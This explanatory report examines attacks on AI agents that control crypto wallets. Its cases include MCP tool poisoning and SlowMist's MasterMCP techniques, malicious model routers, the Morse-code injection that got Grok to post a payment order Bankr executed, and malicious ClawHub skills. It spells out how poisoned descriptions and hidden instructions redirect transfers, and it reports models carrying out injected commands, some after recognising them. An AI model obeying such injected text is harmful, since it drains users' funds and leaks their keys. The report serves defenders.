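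ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, put more of the responsibility on operators. Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025) reports that he told Ars Technica that administrators can set up controls requiring validation and authentication before an agent makes a payment. He has a point, because the developers of a general framework can't know which payments each operator wants. But an operator who connects the X and Ethereum plugins without these controls gets an agent that pays strangers, as the researchers' test agent did.

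Later evidence favors restrictions, at least as the first line of defense. In simulations by Ghosh, a fixed allowlist of contracts, functions, spenders and recipients stopped 100 of 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 100 of 120 harmless ones. The 40 it missed all involved approved contracts, where the attacker changed a price or a token's fee after the check. Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review proposed transactions in 60 attacks. The model stopped 35 but approved every deposit into the fake bridge, while the allowlist refused them all.

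Ghosh designed both the scenarios and a competing defense, so these results aren't estimates of real-world performance. But the fake bridge result should still apply in practice, because an allowlist blocks an unknown contract however convincing its documentation is, while a better model still has to identify the real bridge.

A plugin can also allow limited payments, rather than blocking them all or allowing any amount to any address. For example, it could pay up to $50 a day to five known addresses. An operator could use such a plugin together with a fine-tuned model, and if the model then acted on a false memory, the loss would be small.

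### AgentKit's action providers

Coinbase's AgentKit divides the work similarly. Its plugins, called action providers, each offer the model one or more actions, such as a transfer or a vault deposit. A separate component, the wallet provider, manages the address and signs transactions. The key can stay with Coinbase's wallet service or on the developer's machine.

The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes this as separating the agent's reasoning from its signing authority. This prevents the model from accessing the key, but only a policy or other check before signing limits what the wallet signs. Coinbase's wallet policies can provide that check if the operator sets them up.

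Third-party action providers create an additional risk. In Coinbase's instructions for the Python version, an action that needs the wallet receives the wallet provider as an argument. The sample code uses it to sign whatever message the model supplied. Someone who writes a malicious action provider wouldn't need to trick the model into requesting a harmful signature. They could give an action an innocent name, such as one for checking a price, and have its code use the wallet to sign something else.

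### The 2026 disclosure

On 24 February 2026, the security researcher x402warden reported to Coinbase that AgentKit carried out sensitive actions without a built-in confirmation step. Coinbase had launched Agentic Wallets 13 days earlier. x402warden published the finding on 11 April.

The test was modeled on Coinbase's quickstart guide and used GPT-4o mini. A message told the agent to send 0.00005 ETH to a specific address on Base's test network. The model chose the transfer action, and the wallet sent the test ether without requesting approval. x402warden repeated the transfer several times.

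According to the disclosure, the same setup also exposed effectively unlimited token approvals. These are more dangerous than the transfer because the spender can take tokens later. AgentKit's approval action sends the approval separately, so a failed deposit wouldn't cancel it, whereas it could in the vault deposit example.

The published test gives the agent its instruction as a direct message from the user. If that user is the operator, AgentKit has only followed its operator's instruction. The test therefore shows that a confirmation step is missing, but it does not demonstrate an attack by a malicious plugin or through hidden text on a web page. x402warden gave Coinbase further material privately, so the company may have validated more than the public code contains.

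The missing step matters most when someone other than the operator can write to the agent, as in the ElizaOS test on X. Some AgentKit setups also allow this. Snyk's *coinbase-agentkit* (2026), an automated-style risk report on a skill for using AgentKit, flagged that the skill describes actions for both reading social media posts and moving money.

Coinbase accepted the finding, rated it Medium severity and paid a $2,000 bounty. x402warden objected that the impact went beyond the wallet. AgentKit also offers actions that use SSH, a standard way to control another computer, so an attacker who could steer the model might run commands on a server.

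The severity depends on which action providers the developer has installed. If the developer specifies none, the Python version loads the basic wallet actions, which include ether transfers. Token approvals and SSH come in separate providers, which is a fair reason not to treat every AgentKit agent as a route into a server. It is a weaker defense of the Medium rating for an agent that holds a lot of ether, because the default actions include transfers.

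x402warden also noticed that Coinbase had included a warning about skipping confirmation in AgentKit's provider for web payments but not in its wallet actions. In Coinbase's list of actions, the warning says to use one automatic payment action only when explicitly told to skip the confirmation flow. This is better than nothing, but the model still decides whether someone has told it so. In a companion article, x402warden's *Prompt Injection in Agentic Payment Frameworks* (2026), the researcher recommends confirmation through a separate channel, a block on sensitive actions unless the operator allows them, and quickstart guides that are safe to follow as written.

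On 15 May 2026, Coinbase's page for the AgentKit Python package, then at version 0.7.4, still listed the transfer and approval actions without a confirmation step. In July, Coinbase's *Architecture Explained* described how actions and wallets fit together, also without a confirmation step. Developers who want one have to add it themselves.

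## Poisoned MCP servers: one plugin changing another's transaction

In the ElizaOS attacks, a false memory traveled from Discord to X through a shared database. Agents that use several MCP servers have a similar weakness even if they store no memories. The model reads text from all the servers in a session together, so a server that only reports the weather can influence a transfer made through a wallet server.

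### One context for every server

The agent's software keeps a separate connection to each MCP server, so a weather server can't call the wallet server or read its messages. But both servers' tool descriptions end up in the same model context. Trail of Bits pointed out that a hostile description gets around the separate connections because the model carries out the attack for the malicious server.

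With the old base-mcp package, an attacker could redirect a transfer by changing only the recipient's address. According to the package's documentation, copied in Glama's *Base MCP Server*, the token transfer tool took the token's contract address, the recipient's address and the amount, all supplied by the model. The weather server's description could lead the model to use another recipient even if the user never asked about the weather. The wallet server would then receive an ordinary, valid request and would have no grounds to reject it.

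Users have little chance of noticing the attack. Invariant Labs, the security company that disclosed tool poisoning in April 2025, found that many programs didn't show users the full tool descriptions.

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a puppet attack. In its example, a hostile description tells the model to send every blockchain transfer through a "privacy proxy", which is really the attacker's address. The researchers also tested whether people would install such a server. Twenty participants, most of whom worked in or studied software or AI, picked servers for a travel agent from a simulated marketplace. Four of the 13 servers were malicious, and 15 participants chose at least one of them. Even after learning that there were four, only one participant found them all.

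### SlowMist's demonstrations

The blockchain security company SlowMist built MasterMCP, a malicious server that developers can use to test their systems. In a write-up republished by Coinlive, SlowMist describes connecting MasterMCP to Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7, alongside Toolbox, a legitimate server that manages other MCP servers. The setup had no wallet, so the effects on transactions described below are what the same techniques could do if a wallet server were connected.

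MasterMCP has four attack plugins, according to the copy of its documentation on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. The data poisoning plugin offers a tool called "banana", described as a security check that must run before any other tool. Claude Desktop called banana first. The attacker controls both the description and the result of the supposed check, so with a wallet connected, banana could return a "corrected" recipient just before the model fills in the transfer.

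The second plugin injects instructions into JSON, a common format for structured data. SlowMist set up a website that returned apparently normal JSON with an instruction inside, and the model followed it. The attack works even through an honest server if that server passes on data from a source the attacker controls. In the vault deposit example, a poisoned list of vaults could include a note that deposits require an approval for some other contract. The model would have trouble recognizing the note as false, because YO legitimately requires such an approval for its Gateway.

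The third plugin takes over a function name. Toolbox has a function called remove_server, so SlowMist gave MasterMCP a tool with the same name and claimed in its description that the original was obsolete. When a user asked Toolbox by name to remove a server, Claude Desktop called MasterMCP's version instead. An attacker who took over a deposit function this way would receive the user's request and could return calls that target the wrong contract. But the fake tool wouldn't have the wallet's key, so the model would still have to pass those calls to the real wallet.

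The last plugin makes a cross-server call. The user typed a meaningless request for apples, and MasterMCP's response contained an encoded instruction that made the client use Toolbox to install another MCP server. The attacker controls only one tool's response but can use it to reach a different server's tools. If Toolbox were a wallet server, the attacker could use the same method to request a token approval with themselves as spender.

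SlowMist also had the code editor Cursor open a web page about cakes that had an instruction hidden in its source. Cursor sent local configuration data to the test site. SlowMist didn't report how often any of these attacks failed, so the tests show that the techniques can work but not how reliably.

### The 2025 finding about base-mcp

Superoo7, the head of data and AI at the blockchain project Chromia, demonstrated the attack with an actual wallet server. Hoang (2025), in *New Vulnerability Threatens Crypto Wallets*, reported on 16 April that a poisoned MCP server could make base-mcp send funds to a different recipient, a problem that affected users of Cursor and Claude. In Hoang's example, a user tries to send 0.001 ETH to one address and the money goes to the attacker, while the interface still shows the original details.

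Hoang doesn't specify which part of the interface showed them, which matters for the defense. The model's chat summary is no more reliable here than with Base MCP, but a confirmation box showing the arguments sent to the wallet tool would reveal the attacker's address to a user who checked.

A second developer, Aaronjmars, pointed out that MCP configuration files often contained unencrypted seed phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet can recreate its private keys. SlowMist's cake page had extracted local configuration data from Cursor, so a similar attack could expose any seed phrases stored there.

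Hoang reported no known thefts and no fix. Superoo7 advised users to install servers only from trusted sources, limit their permissions, keep small balances and use a program called MCP-Scan to check for problems. As of June 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the latest change to base-mcp's code as 22 April, six days after Hoang's article. The developers later archived the package, apparently without first publishing a fix for this finding, and a newer version of its documentation, *Base MCP Server*, tells people not to install it.

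Changing base-mcp alone couldn't have removed the poisoned description, which came from another server. But base-mcp's developers could have required the user to approve the final recipient outside the chat, as the 2026 Base MCP does in the wallet.

### How often models obey

Success rates for tool poisoning vary widely, partly because researchers test different attacks. Song and colleagues ran 30 puppet attacks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o followed nearly all the poisoned descriptions in *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of mostly older models, so a model that resists one set of poisoned descriptions may still follow another. *MCPTox* (2025), which used tools from more than 45 real servers, found an average success rate of 36.5%.

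*When the Manual Lies* attributes its results to a "Paradox of Capability", meaning that better models follow instructions more carefully, including malicious ones. Newer evidence only partly supports this. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July with 12 setups, mostly popular agent frameworks. Anthropic's newest models in the study followed fewer than 2% of the attacks, compared with 14.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mistral Large 3 followed 43.7%, twice the rate of its predecessor.

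In that study, each agent had an honest server with file and web tools and a malicious server with a poisoned tool. The user made a harmless request, and the attacker usually wanted the agent to send a secret file to an outside address. Across 45 scenarios, the agent made the harmful tool call in 22.9% of the attacks, which the researchers counted as successes. They confirmed that the secret left the machine in only 12% of those cases. The broader count is more relevant to a wallet that signs whatever the model requests, because the call itself would move the money.

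Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (*COPEX*, 2026) included an attack in which a tool description changes the parameters of the user's request, which is closer to a redirected transfer. They ran it 15 times on each model.

| Model | Aim of the poisoned text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Misuse a trusted tool (Song and colleagues) | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Misuse a trusted tool (Song and colleagues) | 77% |
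| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Misuse a trusted tool (Song and colleagues) | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mainly steal a secret (Shaikh and Montaruli) | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mainly steal a secret (Shaikh and Montaruli) | 12.4% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Mainly steal a secret (Shaikh and Montaruli) | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change a parameter (Birhan and colleagues) | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Change a parameter (Birhan and colleagues) | 67% |
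| Gemini 3.1 | Change a parameter (Birhan and colleagues) | 100% |

GPT-5.5 had very different results in the two tests. The first test probably underestimates the danger to a wallet, because a request to send a secret file to a stranger looks suspicious, while a changed parameter can look routine. The 67% figure is rough, though. In a smaller experiment by the same team, GPT-5.5 followed only one of five such attacks.

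A model can also recognize an attack and carry it out anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 made the harmful call in only ten of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but in four of those ten it first identified the text as a prompt injection.

### Namespaces

A namespace adds the server's name to each tool's name, so two functions called "deposit" remain distinct. The closest measured equivalent is in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, where one framework, Pydantic AI, does not load two tools with the same name. This rule blocked all 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate name and lowered the framework's overall attack success rate to 16.6%. By the paper's counts, about a quarter of the attacks in the remaining scenarios still succeeded.

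Namespaces stop the software from confusing two tools, but the model still has to choose between them. SlowMist's fake remove_server tool relied on a claim that the original was obsolete, which could be just as persuasive with a server name attached to the tool. Birhan and colleagues found that tools imitating legitimate ones succeeded 58.5% of the time. Namespaces also don't stop the banana tool, which has a unique name and relies only on a request to be called first.

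### Separate sessions for wallet tools

An operator can instead keep the wallet in its own session, with only the plugin needed for the deposit. The model then never reads the weather server's description while preparing a transaction. This should stop puppet attacks, which require both servers to be in the same session. No published study seems to have measured how well this works for wallets, so the argument for it is based on how the attack works.

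Separating the research and wallet sessions leaves some gaps. The deposit plugin can return poisoned data, and an agent with shared memory, such as ElizaOS, can bring a false instruction into the new session. Users who want an agent to research yields and then make the deposit may also copy the whole research conversation into the wallet session, including any injected text. It would be safer to transfer only the vault's name and the amount, and to get the address from a list that the research session can't edit.

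Separate sessions also don't protect files. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) notes that local MCP servers are ordinary processes on the user's computer. Unless the operator confines them, a malicious server may be able to read a seed phrase in another server's configuration file without involving the model. A container that restricts each server's file access addresses this, but it doesn't filter the text the server gives the model, so a careful operator needs both containers and separate sessions.

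### Signed and hashed descriptions

*ETDI* (2025) notes that MCP has no built-in way to verify who made a tool, so an attacker can copy a real tool's description and claim to be the same company. *ETDI* proposes signed tool definitions, which would let the agent's software check the publisher. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system already in production that verifies a server's clearance before admitting it and limits the server to an approved list of tools.

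When the user first accepts a plugin's description, the agent's software can store a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes. The software can then raise an alarm if a later version has a different hash. This catches plugins that become malicious after an update. mcp-context-protector, a tool from Trail of Bits, does this.

Neither method shows that the original description was honest. A malicious publisher can sign a poisoned description, and its hash will match at every check. The person approving it may also see less text than the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines invisible characters that reach the model but don't appear on the approval screen. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks using hidden or encoded characters failed all 209 times, so plain text that the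 software never displays is probably the larger problem. Hashing descriptions also doesn't cover the data that tools return, which is where SlowMist's JSON attack took place.

A person or program therefore has to judge the text before approving it. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Birhan and colleagues used a language model to scan both the user's request and the text from tools. Scanning reduced attacks overall but didn't help against attacks that changed parameters, which succeeded in 11 of 20 trials without scanning and 12 of 20 with it.

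Operators can't count on the frameworks to do this validation for them. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library was not the appropriate place for validation, and Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework documents MCP servers as trusted. This position is defensible for a general framework, but it means that anyone who adds even a weather server to an agent with a wallet is in effect trusting that server with the wallet.

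### Model routers

All these defenses assume that the agent's software receives the tool call the model wrote, but a model router can alter that call. Routers are third-party services that forward an agent's requests to companies such as OpenAI, often at a lower price or with one account for many models. The router decrypts each message before passing it on, so it can read everything and change the response. In the vault deposit example, a router could replace the spender after the model had written the correct one, even if no tool description was poisoned.

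Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one drained ether from a researcher's private key.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the researchers ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious activity. One router began attacking only after 50 requests. Another attacked only agents that ran without asking for approval and were working on projects written in Rust or Go. A short trial could easily have missed both. The sample came mostly from the cheap end of the market, so the rates don't apply to large commercial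 services.

The router stole ether worth less than $50 by reading the private key in the traffic, without needing to alter a transaction. Keeping the key away from the model, as ElizaOS and AgentKit do, would have prevented this theft, but would not stop a router from rewriting a transfer request. Shou also wrote on X that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge*. That loss was not part of the experiment.

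Liu and colleagues tried a filter on the user's machine that blocked commands involving unapproved websites or software packages. It stopped every ordinary injection in their tests, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. According to Crosley, Liu's team would rather have model companies sign each tool call so that the agent could detect changes, which no major provider did at the time. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) instead seals the router inside hardware that can prove which code it is running, and reports that this blocked all four types of router attack in the study.

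Operators who don't need a router can avoid the problem by connecting directly to the model company. For those who keep one, approving transactions in a separate wallet app still helps, because the router can't change what the wallet displays. But the router can change the model's explanation in the chat, so the wrong address in the wallet may exactly match the one in the chat.

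## Bankr and Grok: wallet permissions tied to a transferable token

On 4 May 2026, someone on X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to post a payment order. The order moved 3 billion tokens, worth at least $150,000, out of a crypto wallet belonging to Grok's account. Patlan and colleagues had done much the same to an ElizaOS agent, but in a test on a wallet they had set up themselves.

Bankr, a trading service that takes orders in ordinary language, used its regular transfer tool to send the tokens to the address in the order. The attacker didn't need a private key or a bug in a smart contract. The transfer went through because Bankr let the wallet do too much and accepted orders it should have refused. Nobody had tampered with the tool, so this isn't a case of a malicious plugin.

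### How Grok got a wallet

People on X can launch or send tokens by tagging Bankr's bot, @bankrbot, in a post. The first time an account interacts with the bot, Bankr creates a wallet on Base for that account. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), the wallet comes from Privy, a company that connects X logins to crypto wallets, and the account's owner can manage it on Bankr's website. Because the owner doesn't install anything, Bankr can become a plugin for an AI agent without the agent's developers choosing it.

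A user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token that Bankr could launch. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankr launched it. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* dates this to 7 March 2025. Privy (2025) wrote that Grok got Bankr to set up a wallet "for itself", but in The Block's account Grok only answered a question and Bankr acted on the answer.

Other users then got Grok to name 16 more tokens. Part of the trading fees went to Grok's wallet, which had collected more than half a million dollars by 13 March. The fees are probably why the wallet held so much DRB a year later.

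Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, then made the bot ignore Grok, which he said was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". The Block reported no theft at that point. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) classes the episode as a hazard, not an incident, because nobody had reported actual harm.

### From a coded post to a transfer

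CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X and the blockchain record. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply. The translation tagged @bankrbot and asked it to send 3 billion DRB to a particular address. Bankr treated the reply as a valid order and made the transfer on Base.

The attacker's message is no longer on X, so CryptoSlate couldn't examine its wording, which may have included other formatting tricks. The specific encoding matters little for defense, because a filter that recognized Morse code would still miss others. In *How Grok got prompt-injected*, Rivera Campos (2026) recommends treating all decoded text as a possible injection before it reaches any component that can act.

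Checking which contract the transaction called wouldn't have helped either, because the recipient's address appears only in the calldata, as the spender's does in the vault deposit example.

The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and quickly sold them, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. 0xDeployer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. At the reported prices, the remaining 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000.

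Some reports described that 20% as an informal bug bounty. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the incident theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details, and Rivera Campos gives the same order of events. An attacker who had hidden his identity better would have had little reason to return anything, so this recovery is weak evidence that future victims would get their money back.

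### Did a gift unlock the wallet?

In most accounts, the attacker had earlier sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT as a gift, which marked its holder as a member. According to John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, the wallet could make only limited transfers by default. BeInCrypto reports that the gift activated the agent's full transfer capabilities, and Rivera Campos writes that it let the agent bypass the standard transfer limits.

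CryptoSlate instead reports that the attacker found the NFT already in the wallet. AMBCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* say the attacker sent it, though the database adds "reportedly". The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) does not mention the NFT.

| Account | Value of the 3 billion DRB | Origin of the NFT |
|---|---|---|
| BeInCrypto | $150,000–174,000 | Gift from the attacker |
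| Rivera Campos | $150,000–174,000 | Gift from the attacker |
| AMBCrypto | $155,000–180,000 | Gift from the attacker |
| CryptoSlate | $155,000–200,000 | Already in the wallet |
| AI Incident Database | About $200,000 | Reportedly a gift from the attacker |
| OECD | $150,000–200,000 | No mention |

The accounts give the same number of tokens, but their dollar figures depend on when each writer looked up the price, because the attacker's sale made the price swing.

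The disagreement about the NFT may be smaller than it looks, since the attacker could have sent it well before posting the message. The blockchain records the sender and time of every NFT transfer, so it could settle whether this happened. But it can't show what the NFT allowed its holder to do, because Bankr's own software controls that.

The claim that the NFT unlocked transfers is plausible, but Bankr doesn't seem to have confirmed it. In its statement after the attack, as BeInCrypto quotes it, Bankr blames a prompt injection and doesn't mention the NFT. On an undated help page, Bankr calls the original Club NFTs "commemorative collectibles" that don't grant membership, and users now subscribe for $20 a month. If that rule already applied on 4 May, the NFT unlocked nothing and the attack would have worked without it. Bankr may instead have changed the rule because of the attack.

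### Permissions that strangers can grant

The same problem arose without the NFT in 2025, when someone else gave Grok's account a new power by sending it tokens. At the time, an account had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch a new token, and Grok's wallet didn't have enough. The Block reports that someone from the bot's community sent the missing tokens, and Bankr then launched DRB. Bankr has since removed the requirement.

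Anyone who knows a wallet's address can normally send tokens to it without the owner's approval. If software gives a permission to every wallet that holds a certain token, anyone who has that token can give the permission to another wallet by sending the token there. Someone who deliberately kept an agent's wallet restricted could therefore lose that restriction without approving the change or noticing it.

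Token holdings are a reasonable way to unlock a discount or a larger message quota, where an unwanted gift does little harm, but a poor way to unlock anything that increases how much a wallet can lose. CryptoSlate suggests a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities. For example, the token could make a wallet eligible for larger transfers, but the owner would still have to log in and turn them on. Making the membership token non-transferable would also stop strangers from sending one to someone else's wallet.

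A paid subscription avoids most of this problem because it doesn't depend on what other people send. But Bankr lets users subscribe by asking in chat. If Bankr accepted that request in a reply on X, an attacker could get an agent to post it, just as Grok posted the payment order.

### A chatbot's post as a payment order

Even if xAI had unlocked transfers itself, Bankr shouldn't have paid a stranger just because Grok repeated the stranger's words. Bankr said in its statement that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet" and that Bankr doesn't hold the keys. But the attacker never controlled Grok's account. Rivera Campos more accurately writes that anyone who could influence Grok's activity on X effectively controlled the wallet.

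When a person's account posts a payment order, the person usually wants to spend the money, because few people would post one just because a stranger asked them to translate it. Grok, however, routinely answers strangers. X can show that a post came from Grok's account, but not that anyone responsible for the money wanted to spend it. According to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so Bankr had no operator to ask.

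xAI could have helped by filtering Grok's replies for text that looks like a command to another tool, as CryptoSlate suggests. But xAI can't know every bot that acts on public posts, and Grok might have a good reason to mention @bankrbot, for instance when someone asks how the service works. Bankr was in a better position to prevent the loss because it decided which posts counted as orders.

0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hard-coded rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that one model couldn't inject prompts into another. The developers then rewrote the agent and didn't carry the rule over. This explanation is the closest thing to a public post-mortem. A simple precaution would be to send the new version a simulated payment order from Grok before release and check that it refuses.

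Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account that would have stopped the attack regardless of what the NFT did. The block covers only Grok, so any other chatbot that has a Bankr wallet and answers strangers on X could have the same weakness.

### The controls Bankr offers

After the attack, 0xDeployer also pointed to three optional controls. Users can restrict which internet addresses may use an API key (a credential that lets a program connect to Bankr), limit what each key can do, or stop Bankr from acting on replies on X. BeInCrypto presents the controls as new, while CryptoSlate describes them as already available. If they were available on 4 May, nobody had used them to protect Grok's wallet.

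Only the control for X replies addresses this attack, because the order for the DRB transfer came through X. The other two controls apply to programs that connect with a key.

Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated help page, also lists settings that apply to a wallet regardless of how an order arrives. By default, they limit both single transactions and the 24-hour total to $500. The DRB transfer was at least 300 times that amount. Either the caps were introduced later, they didn't cover Grok's wallet, or something had lifted them, as several accounts say the NFT did. Default settings are especially important for a wallet like Grok's, which has no administrator to choose stricter ones.

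Two other settings are off by default. One restricts transfers to approved recipients, with a waiting period. The other blocks arbitrary contract calls but still allows named operations such as swaps. Blocking arbitrary calls probably wouldn't have stopped the DRB transfer, because sending tokens is one of Bankr's ordinary functions. The block would be more useful in the vault deposit example, where a plugin supplies raw calldata.

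Bankr had another security incident later in May. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that Bankr halted transactions after users' wallets were compromised, found that someone had accessed 14 of them and promised to reimburse the owners. Bankr told affected users to stop sending funds to the old addresses, create new seed phrases on clean devices, cancel any open spending permissions and check their devices for malware and rogue browser extensions.

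That advice covers several possible causes, including stolen keys and leftover token approvals, so it doesn't show that the attacker used prompt injection again. A new seed phrase wouldn't have protected Grok's wallet on 4 May, because the attacker never needed the old one.

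## ClawHub: malicious plugins in a public marketplace

Attackers published hundreds of plugins on ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills. Unlike Bankr's transfer tool, these plugins were malicious from the start. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026).

A single command installs a skill by copying its files into a folder on the user's computer. The main file, SKILL.md, tells the model when to use the skill and which commands to run. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that the agent's software runs those commands with the user's privileges. The software doesn't automatically run a skill's separate installation script, but the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill and may carry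 out any installation step in it.

In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). A weather skill can usually read any file its user can read, including one that contains a wallet's key. Base MCP, by contrast, keeps the keys in the wallet app.

### ClawHavoc

At the end of January 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw bot helped with the search, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Of the malicious skills, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc.

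Crypto tools were the most common disguise. Koi counted 111 of them, mostly fake Solana and Phantom wallets and wallet trackers, and separately listed 34 bots for the betting market Polymarket. People who install such tools are likely to have a wallet on the same computer. A request for a key is also more plausible from a wallet tool than from a video downloader.

SlowMist found 472 affected skills, with the same IP addresses and file hashes recurring among them, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem*. OpenSourceMalware found 386 skills that posed as crypto trading tools and all used one control server, which Koi's report also lists. These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. The shared server suggests that most of the listings came from one group or from a few groups using the same tools. SlowMist recommended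 watching for reused infrastructure instead of only removing skills one by one.

On 16 February, Koi raised its count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The new ones included fake security scanners. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* gives a higher figure, at least 1,184, because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. One account, hightower6eu, had uploaded 677 of them.

### From a listing to stolen credentials

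A typical victim might look for a Solana wallet tracker and find a skill with professional-looking documentation. The documentation lists another program under "Prerequisites". Windows users get a link to a password-protected archive, whose contents antivirus scanners can't inspect. Mac users get a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command downloads a script, which then downloads the malware.

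On Macs the malware was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and data from more than 60 crypto wallets. Coinlive reports that the sample SlowMist examined also tricked users into entering their system password.

The malware itself was never on ClawHub. Snyk points out that the attackers could replace it on the outside page without changing the listing. If the user runs the command, a sandbox around the agent does not protect them.

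*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines a skill called yahoofinance that had no finance functions. Its only purpose was to make the agent pass a false installation step to its operator. Someone who would ignore such a command on a strange website might well follow it when their own assistant relays it.

The six other malicious skills Koi found used different methods. Two Polymarket skills had working search functions, but whenever the user ran a search, a line deep in the code gave the attacker remote control of the computer. A weather skill sent the agent's configuration file, which held its credentials, to an outside address.

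### Stealing a key and steering a transaction

In the vault deposit example, even if the agent deposited 100 USDC correctly, with the right vault as spender, someone who had stolen the wallet's key could still take the other 4,900 USDC and the vault shares. The thief can call every contract that the wallet can. Because the thief still has the key after the skill is uninstalled, the owner has to move whatever is left to a new wallet with a new key.

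An attacker can instead steer the agent's own transactions, as in the ElizaOS tests. This gives the attacker less power, and the owner can prevent further losses by removing the skill and canceling its approvals.

ClawHavoc targeted keys and passwords. No published report appears to name a ClawHub skill that replaced the recipient, spender or contract in a transaction its user had requested. Somalkar and Regalado (2026) write in *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* that several crypto skills "manipulated transaction parameters" or redirected funds to attackers' wallets, but they don't name those skills or show any of the transactions.

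The skill the researchers describe in detail, bob-p2p-beta, comes close. It claimed to be a marketplace where agents buy each other's services with a token called $BOB. It had users store a Solana private key unencrypted and buy $BOB, which the researchers considered worthless. For each purchase, a remote server supplied the recipient's wallet address and a script paid automatically. An automated audit in ClawHub's *Bob P2P* (2026) found no clearly documented confirmation step, spending limit or allowlist. Whoever ran the server could therefore choose where the money went.

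It is less clear that anyone lost money this way. Somalkar and Regalado traced the server's wallet to the creator of $BOB, but one of the two servers offered no services at the time and the other was offline. ClawHub showed about 1,700 downloads of the skill but only one installation. The marketplace's audit found the design dangerous but consistent with its stated purpose, whereas Somalkar and Regalado call it a scam.

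Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented another skill that steered payments, called letssendit. Its instructions had agents pool SOL, Solana's own currency, in the publisher's wallet. The publisher would then buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents, and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. An operator who hadn't read the instructions would have been unlikely to expect these payments, although the skill didn't alter existing ones. Unit 42 gives no figure for losses.

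A third skill was supposed to help agents mint NFTs on Base. It asked for an Ethereum-type private key and told the agent to always follow hints from its server. In ClawHub's *BOB* (2026), the scanner warns users not to provide a long-term key but doesn't report a theft.

Attackers probably prefer stealing keys because it is easier. The same rented program works against dozens of wallets, even if the victim's agent never trades, while a false spender is useful only when the agent makes a suitable transaction. Researchers may also have missed some cases of steering, since they mostly searched for malware and leaked credentials.

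### The study of 98,380 skills

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies to confirm malicious behavior in a sandbox, didn't include ClawHub. It covered 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two directories of skills hosted on GitHub.

The researchers first searched for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects API keys, and used GPT-5.2 to find manipulative instructions. They ran each of the remaining 4,287 candidates several times in an isolated container with fake credentials and a 60-second limit, and recorded its network connections and file access. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious.

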